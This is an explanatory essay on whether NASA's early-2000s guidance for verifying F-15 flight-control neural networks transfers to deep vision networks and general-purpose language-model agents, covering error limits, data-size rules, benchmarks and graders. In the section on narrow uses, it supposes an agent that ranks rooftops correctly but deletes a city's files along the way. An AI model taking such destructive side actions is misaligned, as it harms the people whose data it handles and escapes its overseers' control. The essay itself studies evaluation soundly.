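# Whether NASA's guidance on verifying neural networks applies to deep and general-purpose models

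## What NASA recommended, and for which networks

Between about 2002 and 2010, NASA and its contractors published several reports and books on how to check a neural network before an aircraft depends on it. Most of this work grew out of NASA's tests of neural networks in the flight control system of a modified F-15 fighter. The main document is *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (2002), which Mackall, Nelson and Schumann wrote for two NASA centres, Dryden and Ames. Below, "the NASA guidance" refers to all of these reports and books.

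The networks on the F-15 were tiny by today's standards. Engineers now want to use far larger ones in aircraft, for instance to find a runway in a camera image, and companies sell general-purpose language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Whether the NASA guidance applies to these newer systems depends on what NASA assumed about the network when making each recommendation.

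### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a mathematical function assembled from many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

y = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The F-15 network's curve was the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which is almost straight near zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next.

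Engineers set a neural network's weights by training it on examples, each pairing an input with the correct output. A training algorithm measures the network's error on these examples and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The F-15 team used the Levenberg-Marquardt method, which starts by adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the error most steeply, then switches near a minimum to a faster technique that uses the error's curvature. Training can fail without obvious signs. The algorithm may settle in a local minimum, a set of weights with a lower error than any nearby set but not the lowest possible. A network can also fit its training examples well and do badly on others. Engineers therefore test it on a separate set of examples. A network generalises if it performs as required on inputs that were not used in training.

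Mackall and colleagues divide networks into pre-trained and online-learning networks. Engineers fix a pre-trained network's weights before flight, so the same input always produces the same output. An online-learning network's weights keep changing while it operates. The difference matters a great deal to testers, because with fixed weights they can work out what the output should be and compare it with the actual output.

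That checking consists of verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it serves its intended use. Mackall and colleagues repeat the engineers' slogans for them, "Build the Product Right" and "Build the Right Product". The definitions have hardly changed since. IEEE (2024), the engineers' professional body, keeps the same pair in the current edition of its Standard 1012 on verification and validation. Pullum, in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, holds that the high-level definitions do not change when a system contains AI. The disagreement is therefore over what counts as evidence, with little dispute about the definitions themselves.

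### The flight control system on the F-15

According to Mackall and colleagues, at least ten aircraft had major flight control failures in the thirty years before 2002, with more than 1,100 deaths. Conventional flight control systems rely on fixed assumptions about how the aircraft responds, and those assumptions become false if a rudder jams or a piece of wing is lost. The project described in NASA's *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) was meant to let software learn the aircraft's changed behaviour in flight so that the pilot could still land. Its second objective was to develop procedures for verifying and validating neural networks in flight-critical software.

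The system centres on numbers called stability and control derivatives, which Mackall and colleagues also call stability coefficients. Each one describes how strongly a force or turning moment on the aircraft changes with another quantity, such as the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) or the position of a control surface. With the right values, a controller can calculate how far to move each surface.

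In the first version of the system, Generation I, a pre-trained network supplied baseline values of these derivatives, learned from wind-tunnel data. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, describes it as working like a lookup table but using much less memory than the tables it replaced. A separate algorithm, parameter identification, estimated the actual derivatives from the aircraft's response and flagged whether each estimate had passed a set of confidence tests. The difference between the estimate and the baseline then went to an online-learning network called Dynamic Cell Structure.

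Unlike the layered network described above, Dynamic Cell Structure keeps a map of points, each standing for a region of flight conditions, and returns the value stored at the point nearest to a new input. As data arrive, it moves points, adds new ones, and strengthens or drops the links between them. On the F-15 it learned only from estimates flagged as valid, and because it stored corrections by flight condition, it could recall them later. The controller was designed to take the baseline plus the correction, combine it with the pilot's commands, and recalculate its own settings ten times a second.

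In spring 1999, NASA flew only the pre-trained part of the system. Davidson, Bosworth, Jacobson and colleagues (2003), in *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System*, report that the team first recorded the network's outputs without using them for control. The team then let the network feed the controller, while the pilot could quickly switch back to the conventional mode. The results they list include the flight qualification of a neural-network control system and handling qualities of the best grade.

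Williams-Hayes also reports that the engineers had trained the network on aerodynamic data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. Nobody noticed until after the 1999 flights, when the team traced degraded handling in pitch to the wrong values. The episode shows why verification and validation are separate jobs, because a network can reproduce its training data accurately and still describe a different aircraft. When the project resumed in 2001, the team decided not to retrain the network, to see whether the online part would find the error.

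In the summer of 2003 the team flew the full Generation I system, and the parameter identification algorithm and Dynamic Cell Structure together detected a wrong baseline in real time. One derivative, the change of pitching moment with angle of attack, needed a correction of more than 50 percent. But the flights were "open-loop", so the corrections went to a recorder and to the ground but never reached the controller. By then the algorithm was also estimating only 13 of the original 26 derivatives, because correlated movements of the control surfaces had disrupted the estimates of the rest. When Williams-Hayes put the corrections into a simulation, the predicted handling rose from the middle of three military grades to the top one. That is decent evidence that the corrections were right, though it comes from a simulator fed with flight data and not from an aircraft using the corrections.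 In NASA's announcement (2003), the project manager, John Carter, spoke of a step toward "learning, thinking, aircraft", but the announcement also describes the parameter identification algorithm as passive.

A learning network did influence the controls in a later design, Generation II. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes how this network learned from the errors left over by an ordinary controller and added its own corrections to the commands. According to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, NASA engaged the network in 2006 and let it learn in flight while the flight control system simulated aircraft failures. Mackall and colleagues did not have this experience to draw on in 2002, when the only network they had seen at work in a controller was the pre-trained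 one.

### How small the networks were

An appendix to the 2002 report gives sample requirements for the pre-trained network, which show what kind of network the guidance was written for. The network has eight inputs: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip angle, and the positions of four sets of control surfaces (stabilator, canard, rudder and aileron). It is made up of sub-networks, each with three to five of these inputs and one or two hidden layers (layers between input and output). Together they produce 44 output values, though elsewhere in the report Mackall and colleagues mention 26 coefficients and derivatives for the network that flew. The network must use less than 512 kilobytes of program memory and 256 kilobytes of working memory, and run about 40 times a second on a Motorola 88000 processor. The training data consist of 34 sets of roughly 500 to 100,000 records each.

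The requirements do not state the number of weights, but the 512-kilobyte memory limit leaves room for at most about 131,000 at four bytes each. The true number was probably far lower. In a worked example in the same report, Johann Schumann trains a network with two inputs, eight hidden neurons and one output to reproduce a surface with a sharp step, such as might appear at the transition to supersonic flight. That network has 24 weights, plus eight biases in its hidden neurons.

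In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues warned in 2005 that the networks used in modern control applications typically have "dozens of parameters", often more than the controlled system has degrees of freedom. They argued that many different sets of weights can therefore be locally optimal, and training may end at a different one each time. Language models today have billions of weights, and the largest have more than a trillion.

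### The recommendations and their premises

Much of the 2002 report is ordinary software practice. Mackall and colleagues took an existing standard for the software life cycle and added what a neural network required at each stage. Their advice on contracts, staffing, documentation and testing program code applies to almost any software. They also note that verifying a network's code is separate from verifying its training. A program that multiplies and adds correctly can still compute the wrong function, because the function depends on the weights.

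The advice about the learned function is therefore the part worth testing against newer systems. Most of it is in the 2002 report. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, also at Ames and Dryden, made an important addition by building a tool that calculates the uncertainty of the network's output during flight. Recommendations in the table come from Mackall and colleagues unless the row names somebody else.

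The right-hand column lists what must be true of a network before each recommendation can support the conclusion an engineer wants to draw from it. The NASA authors seldom state these premises. Schumann came closest, warning that the numerical issues he described are "often treated as implicit assumptions" and advising engineers to check whether each assumption is correct.

| Recommendation | What engineers should do | Premise |
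| --- | --- | --- |
| Known target function | Compare the network's outputs with the desired values and hold the errors within stated limits | Somebody can obtain the correct output for any test input without using the network |
| Data-size rule | Match the number of training examples to the number of weights, at 100 examples per weight for a 1% error | Weights are few enough for the examples to outnumber them, and their number measures how much data the network needs |
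| Input coverage | Train over the entire domain, with data representative of what the network will meet in use | Inputs are few, named and bounded, so an engineer can describe the domain and look for gaps |
| Sensitivity analysis | Calculate how much each output moves when an input moves slightly, and investigate sudden jumps | The true function is mostly smooth, and a small change in an input means a small change in the world |
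| Stability proofs | Prove mathematically that the adapting algorithm settles down | Equations describe the controlled system, and it has an equilibrium to settle at |
| Tests of rising fidelity | Move from desktop simulation to simulators with flight hardware and then to the aircraft | Simulators reproduce the relevant physics, and the network behaves in use as it did under test |
| Confidence estimates (Gupta and colleagues) | Calculate an interval around the output during operation | The interval widens when the output becomes less reliable |
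| Output limits | Check every output against a valid range and clip values that fall outside it | Engineers can tell in advance which values are acceptable, and an error inside the range does tolerable harm |

The stability proof that Mackall and colleagues have in mind uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy. It is zero at equilibrium and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step until the system reaches equilibrium. If an engineer can find such a function, the system cannot drift away from equilibrium. Output limits are one way to restrict what a learned component may command. Jacklin and colleagues apply the same idea to the system's architecture, writing that in nearly all cases a non-adaptive supervisory controller has to govern the adaptive one.

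The premises in the table also depend on one another, because many of them rely on the pre-trained network being a compact copy of data that NASA already had. The engineers had a detailed simulation of the aircraft, so they could generate as many test points as they liked, say where the data stopped, recognise a jump that should not be there, and write down a plausible range for each coefficient. Without a known function, comparing outputs, measuring coverage, analysing sensitivity and setting output limits all become harder.

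This problem affects the stability proofs less, because they concern how a system changes over time and require equations of motion rather than a table of right answers.

### What the 2002 report left out

The largest gap is online learning, which was the purpose of the whole project. Mackall and colleagues say they concentrate on pre-trained networks and do not cover online-learning networks comprehensively, because NASA research on those was still under way. For Dynamic Cell Structure, they list a few activities: comparing one version of the program with another, inspecting graphs of the output, testing each module of code, and examining the whole boundary between regions of the map, not just its corners and midpoints. These checks are sensible, but they make a weak case for safety. Two versions of a program can agree because they share a mistake, and a graph of what the network has learned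 so far cannot show what it will learn during the next hour of flight.

Jacklin and colleagues took up the missing subject three years later and found three difficulties: learning may never reach the right answer, may reach it too late, or may become unstable on the way. Varying starting conditions make the first difficulty worse. An engineer could make learning repeatable by starting it from the same state every time, but an adaptive controller may have to restart in mid-flight, after a reboot or when the pilot switches it on. Another difficulty is that once the aircraft is flying well, the control commands hardly change, so the learning algorithm fits itself to sensor noise. Jacklin and colleagues discuss ways around each of these problems and call the field an area of intense research. They also advise engineers to consider whether a learning system is needed at all, since switching between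 precomputed settings is often good enough.

The 2002 report's guidance is preliminary, even for pre-trained networks. Schumann opens his appendix by saying that nobody had yet developed standard methods for verifying and validating such networks, and he offers starting points and ideas rather than solutions. The sample requirements describe software that NASA had flown as Class B, its category for experimental vehicles. Mackall and colleagues say that these requirements contain only some of the information that a specification for Class A, manned flight vehicles, would need. They also leave out the landing configuration and the effects of thrust vectoring. The report therefore does not set a certification standard against which a language model could be judged.

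### The books that followed

NASA's contractors continued this work in *Verification and validation of neural networks* (Taylor, Darrah and Moats, 2003), which explained why neural networks are difficult to verify. A learning algorithm trains the network from data instead of a programmer writing instructions, so the result does not fit the usual ways of developing and certifying software. Testing with data similar to the training data was one of the few methods available.

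The book *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2006) then collected the more promising techniques. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility had contracted the Institute for Scientific Research, a partner in the F-15 project, to do the research. Taylor describes the book as the outcome of the first steps and says a comprehensive guide will follow.

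The guide appeared a year later. Pullum, Taylor and Darrah (2007) wrote *Guidance for the verification and validation of neural networks* as a supplement to IEEE Standard 1012-1998, an earlier edition of the standard already mentioned. An engineer following the standard could therefore look up what to add for a neural network at each stage, from acquisition through development to operation and maintenance. The book also covers several topics not in the table above, including hazard analysis, monitors that check the network during operation, and rule extraction, which means deriving human-readable rules from a trained network. Martha Wetherholt, NASA's manager for software assurance and safety, endorsed the book as a resource for "the systems we are building today and into tomorrow".

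### Transfer, and three cases to test it on

NASA's recommendations vary too much for a single answer to whether they still apply. A recommendation transfers in full if an engineer who follows it as written can still draw the conclusion it was meant to support. It transfers in purpose if its aim still applies but the engineer needs different evidence to achieve it, and it fails to transfer if neither condition holds.

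Two minor recommendations in the 2002 report differ in how well they transfer to large networks. Mackall and colleagues tell engineers to verify that loading a trained network into a new system has not altered its weights. This transfers in full, because a computer can compare two files whether they hold fifty weights or a trillion. They also call the visual inspection of graphs an excellent way to verify a network's code. A person can plot a function of three inputs a slice at a time and spot a strange bump, but nobody can do that with a million inputs. It is still worth having a person look for odd behaviour, so at most the purpose of this advice transfers, not the method.

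The recommendations in the table are tested on three cases. One is the small, pre-trained F-15 flight-control network as described in the sample requirements, with eight inputs and a known aerodynamic function.

Another is a deep vision network that finds a runway. A deep network has many layers and usually learns from raw data, in this case the image from a camera on an approaching aircraft. A black-and-white picture of a thousand by a thousand pixels gives it a million inputs, and no single pixel is meaningful by itself the way altitude is. The network otherwise resembles the F-15 network. It has one task, its engineers fix the weights before flight, and there is a right answer because a surveyor can measure the runway's position.

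The remaining case is a general-purpose language model acting as an agent. The model takes in text and produces text, and surrounding software turns some of the output into actions such as running a program, editing a file or sending a message. Users choose the task when they type it in, so engineers have no list of tasks beforehand. People would disagree about what a correct result looks like for many of these tasks.

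The runway network is included to distinguish the size of modern networks from the openness of what people ask of them, since critics of the old guidance tend to conflate the two. If a recommendation works for the F-15 network but fails for the runway network, the likely cause is the number of weights or the raw, high-dimensional input. If it fails only for the agent, the cause is probably that nobody has specified the task, rather than the network's size.

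## Testing against a known correct answer

The simplest test in the NASA guidance is to give the network an input and measure how far its output is from the correct one. The test works only if an engineer can find the correct output without using the network. On the F-15, this was easy. Mackall and colleagues describe the pre-trained network's output as "a known mathematical function" of its inputs, and a detailed simulation of the aircraft gave them the function's value for any input they chose.

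### The error limits for the F-15 network

The 2002 report includes a small sample of the data, showing one coefficient at Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4 degrees, for sideslip angles from 0 to 20 degrees, including 0, 2, 5 and 7.5. The test data use angles in between, such as 3.5 degrees. The correct value there is 0.00065, the average of the values at 2 and 5 degrees (0.000371 and 0.00093), and the other test values in the sample fit the same pattern. The known function therefore appears to be a table with straight lines between its entries, and the test measures how well the network reproduces that table. It cannot detect mistakes in the table itself, such as the values for square nozzles.

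The sample requirements set two limits for each coefficient. The largest error must be less than about 15% of the range over which the coefficient varies, and the root-mean-square error, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large errors, must be less than about 5% of that range. If yᵢ is the network's output at test point i, tᵢ the correct value, N the number of test points and R the range, then:

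max |yᵢ − tᵢ| < 0.15 R

√( (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − tᵢ)² ) < 0.05 R

Engineers need both limits because the average error can be low even when the network performs poorly in part of the training envelope. Mackall and colleagues warn that a low mean squared error does not show that the network has learned adequately over the entire envelope.

An error tolerance of 15 percent of the range is generous. In the printed sample, the coefficient runs from about −0.0071 to 0.0073, so an error of 0.002 would pass. That error is more than twice the correct value at 5 degrees of sideslip, so the network's output there could have the wrong sign and still meet the requirement.

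Whether such errors are acceptable depends on how much error the aircraft can tolerate, and the sample requirements include a study of this. Engineers raised each of three main stability and control derivatives by 100% and cut each by 50%. Two of these derivatives describe how the pitching moment changes with angle of attack and with stabilator position. In every case the aircraft had to keep acceptable flying qualities, and the control system had to keep its gain and phase margins, which measure how much extra amplification or delay a control loop can take before it becomes unstable, within limits. Elsewhere in the report, Mackall and colleagues suggest working out the network's maximum error from a similar analysis of the control system's gains. They ask for more accuracy near the speed of sound, where the gains can change rapidly.

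The study does not fully justify the 15% limit. It covers only three derivatives, while the network has 44 outputs, and the report does not explain how the limit was derived from the study's figure. The limit is also a percentage of a derivative's range, while the study's figure is a percentage of its value. For a derivative close to zero, 15% of the range can be far more than 100% of the value. But the method is sound. The engineers found out how much error the derivatives could contain before the aircraft flew badly, so the network's error could be judged by its effect on flight.

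### A runway has no definition in pixels

NASA still uses the same basic test for newer networks. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA memorandum, defines error as the difference between a network's output and the required response. The network fails on an input if the error exceeds the bounds in the requirements. Schumann, who contributed to the 2002 report, co-wrote the memorandum.

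For a network that finds a runway, the required response comes from a label, which marks where the runway is in the image. Labels can be very accurate when engineers know the runway's surveyed position and the camera's position and orientation, because they can then calculate where the runway's corners should appear in the image.

But they can do this only for images that somebody has taken or generated and then labelled. The F-15 engineers could choose any eight input values within the stated ranges and use the simulation to calculate the correct answer. A million pixel values chosen this way would almost never form a picture of anything, so there would usually be no runway to locate.

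The written requirements also do not define a runway in terms of pixels. If engineers could write such a definition, they could program the detector directly instead of training a network. The people who label the images therefore have to decide what the requirements leave open, such as whether the paved shoulder counts as runway or how to mark a runway half hidden by cloud. If two labellers decide differently, the training data contain both answers, and neither breaks a requirement. Agogino and colleagues accept that data can be seen as instances of the requirements on the trained model's behaviour.

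This complicates traceability, the practice of linking each requirement to the part of the system that implements it and to the tests that check it. With those links, engineers can show that they have left nothing out and added nothing unwanted. According to Agogino and colleagues, engineers cannot readily link high-level requirements to training data for functions like perception. They say it is easy to trace data back to the stated operating conditions when the inputs are few and measurable, such as airspeed and altitude. The F-15 network had inputs of this kind.

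The memorandum also warns that the usual measures of a model's performance are hard to relate to safety objectives. Suppose two detectors have an average error of two pixels over a thousand images. One is two pixels out every time, while the other is perfect on 998 images and a thousand pixels out on the remaining two. Only the second could send an aircraft towards a field. It would fail a limit on the largest error, like NASA's 15%, if the two bad images were in the test set.

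The F-15 team's study of the aircraft carries over better than the memorandum's warning might suggest, because a runway's position is a physical quantity, just as a derivative is. Engineers can shift the reported runway sideways in a simulator, a few metres at a time, and see when the approach becomes unacceptable. This test gives them a justified error limit, but it can't show how often the network will exceed that limit on unlabelled images.

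The purpose of the recommendation to compare outputs with known values therefore still applies to the runway network. Engineers still need a correct answer from outside the network, but they also have to show that the labels are right and that the score measures something relevant to the landing. Agogino and colleagues ask for verification of the labels and for an analysis showing that the performance measures preserve the intent of the higher-level requirements.

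### What replaces the correct answer for a language model

A general-purpose model acting as an agent has a more basic problem, because nobody has specified the function it should compute. If a user asks for a letter of complaint to a landlord, hundreds of different letters would be acceptable. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) contrasts mathematics, which has objective criteria for success, with the many situations that have no single morally correct answer everyone can agree on.

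Developers therefore test these models with substitutes for the correct answer. The one closest to NASA's method is a task whose result a program can check. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programming, has 500 tasks taken from real problems in open-source Python software. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code. Hidden tests then check whether the change solves the problem without breaking anything else.

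These tests turned out to be an unreliable measure of correctness. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or description. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. In one task, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the review covered only tasks that the model had struggled with. But even if every other task were perfect, about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks would be faulty.

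OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have been passing some of the broken ones.

For safety, a test that passes incomplete work is more dangerous than one that fails correct work, which is fairly harmless because it only makes a model look worse than it is. OpenAI found both faults in the benchmark. For 9.4% of it, OpenAI's human reviewers most often chose inadequate test coverage as the problem.

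METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the same danger in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes written by AI, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had only one attempt, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do, but better evidence about the tests. Expert judgement is not a fixed standard either, since the maintainers approved only 68% of 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted.

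When no program can check the result, developers use people or other models as graders. How well graders agree depends heavily on what they judge. In *GDPval* (2025), experts ranked whole pieces of professional work, taking over an hour for each comparison. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specification design, people and models decided whether answers met individual criteria. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) used more specific criteria, each stating the expected value, tolerance or property.

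| Study | What the graders judged | Agreement between human graders | Agreement between model and human graders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *GDPval* | Which whole piece of work is better | 71% | 66% |
| *SLR-Eval* | Whether an answer meets each criterion | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| Singh and colleagues | Whether a piece of work meets each criterion, with the expected result written down | 99.8% | 96.2% |

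The figures are not strictly comparable, because the tasks differ and Singh and colleagues left out the less important criteria when they measured agreement. Still, it makes sense that most of the disagreement disappears once somebody has written down what a correct result contains. The written answer can still be wrong, even when there is agreement.

Model graders may also be less reliable on answers written by language models, which are what they most often have to grade. *BenGER* (2026) tested them on answers to problems in German law. For whether the result was correct, the model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.76 on answers written by people but only 0.62 on answers written by language models. One grader passed a statistical test of whether it could replace a human expert when grading the human-written answers, but failed the same test on the model-written ones. The study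 had few human reviewers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### Written specifications of behaviour

Some developers have also published specifications of how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec covers matters such as honesty, risky requests and conflicting instructions. It looks like the missing requirement, and OpenAI tests its models against it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts based on the document, each with a short note on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking graded the models' answers, including its own, and marked GPT-4o as compliant on 72% of the prompts and itself on 89%.

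Some of these prompts have answers as easy to check as a coefficient. In one, a developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku no matter what, and a user asks for three, so only a reply of one haiku complies. Many other rules require judgement. OpenAI compares the document to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs interpretation.

Other researchers have found that the interpretation of specifications varies. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a 2025 paper, put twelve models through more than 300,000 scenarios in which they had to choose between competing values. The scenarios exposed principles that contradicted each other and passages that models interpreted differently. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. *SpecEval* (Ahmed et al., 2026) checked 16 models against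 their developers' specifications, using each developer's own model as the judge, and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. When a model does not reliably meet its specification in such a test, the specification, the model or the judge is at fault, and the score alone does not show which. The F-15 engineers did not have this problem because their simulation did not depend on the network.

The compliance scores also have the problem that Agogino and colleagues described for perception. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute percentages too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often similar cases occur in real use. The prompts are also simple, everyday text requests, and none involve agents. An 89% score therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent will do something harmful.

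### Narrow uses of a general-purpose model

These are arguments against testing a general-purpose model for every possible use. But companies often want the model for one job, and they can write a specification for that job even though nobody can write one for the model as a whole.

Singh and colleagues built tasks that extend this approach to the work of AI agents. One task asks an agent to screen a city's buildings for rooftop solar panels, using maps, elevation data and written screening rules, and to rank the five best council buildings. The report could take many forms, but the data and the rules determine the ranking. An expert solved each task beforehand and wrote the grading criteria, 71 per task on average, and a second expert reviewed the task. The grader compares the agent's work with the stated values without solving the task again. This is essentially NASA's test, with a list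 of expected results in place of the aerodynamic table. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, earned 73.3% of the available marks.

Each task takes three to eight hours of an expert's time, and correct answers exist only for the 200 tasks that experts have worked through. A language model with one narrow job is therefore in much the same position as the runway network. The purpose of the recommendation still applies, with worked examples replacing labelled images. A company that uses a model to read totals from invoices could also copy the F-15 team's study by deliberately feeding wrong totals into its accounts system, seeing which ones lead to wrong payments, and setting the permitted error accordingly.

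A specification of the result doesn't cover what an agent does to produce it. An agent could rank rooftops perfectly but delete the city's files in the process, and it would still meet every criterion for the ranking. According to OpenAI, the Model Spec addresses side effects through considerations to balance against finishing the task, such as avoiding irreversible actions and keeping actions proportionate to the goal. These considerations don't provide a correct value to compare with. And if users can enter any request, the recommendation fails for everything outside the specified job, because nobody has decided what the right output would be.

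## How much data is enough

Once engineers have correct answers to train and test with, they need to decide how many are enough. Mackall and colleagues offer a formula. If N is the number of training examples, W the number of weights and ε the error the engineers will accept, then:

N ≥ W/ε

The inequality sign is hard to read in NASA's scanned copy, but its direction is clear from the sentence below the formula, which states that N should be 100 times the number of weights for a 1% error.

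Mackall and colleagues also advise engineers to keep W small. A network with too many weights may do badly on test data, so engineers should look for the lowest error they can reach with the fewest weights. They can grow a small network or shrink a large one.

Both pieces of advice are based on the idea that the number of weights in a network indicates how much data it needs. This idea does not hold for large networks, and its theoretical basis was weak even for the F-15, though many engineers believed it in 2002.

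### The rule applied to the F-15

No sub-network in the F-15 sample requirements has more than five inputs. Suppose a five-input sub-network has 20 hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron has five weights and a bias, so the hidden layer has 120 numbers to train, and the output neuron adds 20 weights and a bias. The total is 141, so the engineers would need about 14,100 examples for a 1% error.

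The project's 34 training sets each had roughly 500 to 100,000 records. The largest would be ample for this network, but the smallest would support only five weights at a 1% error, one fewer than a network with three inputs and a single hidden neuron has, counting biases. At a 5% error, 500 records would support 25 weights, enough for four hidden neurons. The requirements don't give weight counts, so we can't tell from them whether the sub-networks followed the rule.

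N is also easy to inflate. Engineers could produce a million more F-15 records by interpolating linearly between table entries, and the network would learn nothing new about the aircraft. Mackall and colleagues similarly warn that extra patterns with no new information slow training and add nothing to it.

### A theorem about yes-or-no answers

Mackall and colleagues give no source for the formula, but it probably came from *Neural Smithing* (Reed and Marks, 1999), a textbook they cite several times for other points. Reed and Marks state the same rule of thumb and connect it to a theorem that Baum and Haussler proved in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?* (1989). Baum did this research at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory under an agreement with NASA. Baum and Haussler credit the rule of thumb to Widrow in 1987 and say that it "appears to work fairly well in practice".

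The theorem is about networks that sort inputs into two classes. A set of N examples has 2ᴺ possible labellings, because each example can be in either class. A good fit to the training examples is unlikely to be luck if the network can produce only a tiny fraction of these labellings by changing its weights, but it proves nothing if the network can produce all of them. A network's VC dimension, named after the mathematicians Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of examples for which it can produce every labelling.

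Baum and Haussler found that a network with W weights (biases included) and h neurons can label N examples in at most (ehN/W)ᵂ ways, where e is about 2.718. The network with 141 weights has 21 neurons, so it can label 14,100 examples in at most about 10⁵³⁰ of the more than 10⁴²⁴⁴ possible ways.

From this limit, they worked out how many examples are enough:

N ≥ (32W/ε) ln(32h/ε)

If engineers have this many random examples and find weights that misclassify at most a fraction ε/2 of them, they can be almost certain that the network will misclassify at most a fraction ε of future examples.

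For the 141-weight network and a 1% error, the formula gives about 5 million examples, some 350 times the 14,100 under NASA's rule. Baum and Haussler also proved that, for some distributions of inputs, any training method given fewer than about 310 examples has at least a 1% chance of ending up with too high an error. They thought their formula's constant of 32 was far too high and expected the true one to be closer to 1. NASA's rule drops both the constant and the logarithm from the theorem, so it rests on experience and not on the proof.

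Other versions of the theory lead to even larger numbers. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) works through a bound that also covers networks that fit their training data badly. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Under this bound, a network with 10,000 weights needs about 32 million examples for its measured error to be within 5 percentage points of its true error, while NASA's rule for a 5% error gives 200,000. According to the survey *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022), a wide range of sample sizes would remain possible even if engineers knew a network's VC dimension exactly.

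### Why the theorem does not fit the F-15 network

Baum and Haussler assume that the training examples are independent random draws from some distribution, and that future inputs come from the same distribution. The F-15 training data came from a database of aerodynamic values at chosen flight conditions, so they weren't random draws. An aircraft's successive altitudes in flight aren't independent random draws either, since each is very close to the last.

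The theorem also covers only neurons that output −1 or 1. The F-15 network used tanh, a smooth function, and smooth neurons can produce many more labellings. Koiran and Sontag proved in the 1990s that networks of neurons with continuous outputs can have a VC dimension at least as large as the square of the number of weights. For 141 weights, the square is 19,881. Replacing W with that number in NASA's rule raises the requirement from 14,100 examples to about 2 million.

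The largest mismatch is in the meaning of ε. In the theorem, ε is the proportion of future cases that the network gets wrong, but the F-15 network produces numbers that are each off by some amount, and its requirements limit the size of those errors. A 1% error could mean that one output in a hundred is badly wrong, or that every output is wrong by 1% of its range, and these would have different effects on an aircraft. The F-15 network also has several continuous outputs, and Reed and Marks point out that the bounds do not apply to such networks.

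An engineer who followed the rule on the F-15 therefore could not conclude that the network's error would be 1%. This mattered little there, because the team could check the trained network against the simulation at as many points as it liked. But the rule is useful only as a reminder not to fit many weights to a few records, even for the network NASA wrote it for.

The rule would do more harm with the runway network. It would require a billion labelled images for a deep vision network with ten million weights to reach a 1% error, more than any airport survey will supply. An engineer who followed the rule would have to abandon the network or make it much smaller, though neither may be necessary. There was evidence before 2002 that a network can need far less data than the rule requires. LeNet-5, a 1998 network that reads handwritten digits, had about 60,000 weights and learned from 60,000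 images. It misread about 1% of the test digits, an error rate for which the rule would have required six million training images.

### Tokens and weights in language models

Language models learn from text divided into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. During the main stage of training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. If every token counts as one example, the rule is easy to apply to models whose developers publish the number of weights and training tokens. The figures below come from *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), technical reports on Chinese models with downloadable weights. The last column is W/N, the error for which the data would be sufficient under the rule.

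| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight | W/N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 15.5 | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 21 | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 113 | 0.9% |

Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the 100 examples per weight that NASA recommended for a 1% error, but it is weaker than DeepSeek's Pro model, which scored higher on 22 of 24 benchmarks when DeepSeek tested both after this stage of training. On Simple-QA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Flash answered 30.1% correctly, an error rate of about 70%, while Pro answered 55.2% correctly.

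It is also unclear which weights to count. All three models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the weights process each token. Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token, Flash 13 billion and Kimi K2 32 billion. If only those weights are counted, the models had roughly 670, 2,500 and 480 tokens per weight, and all three pass easily.

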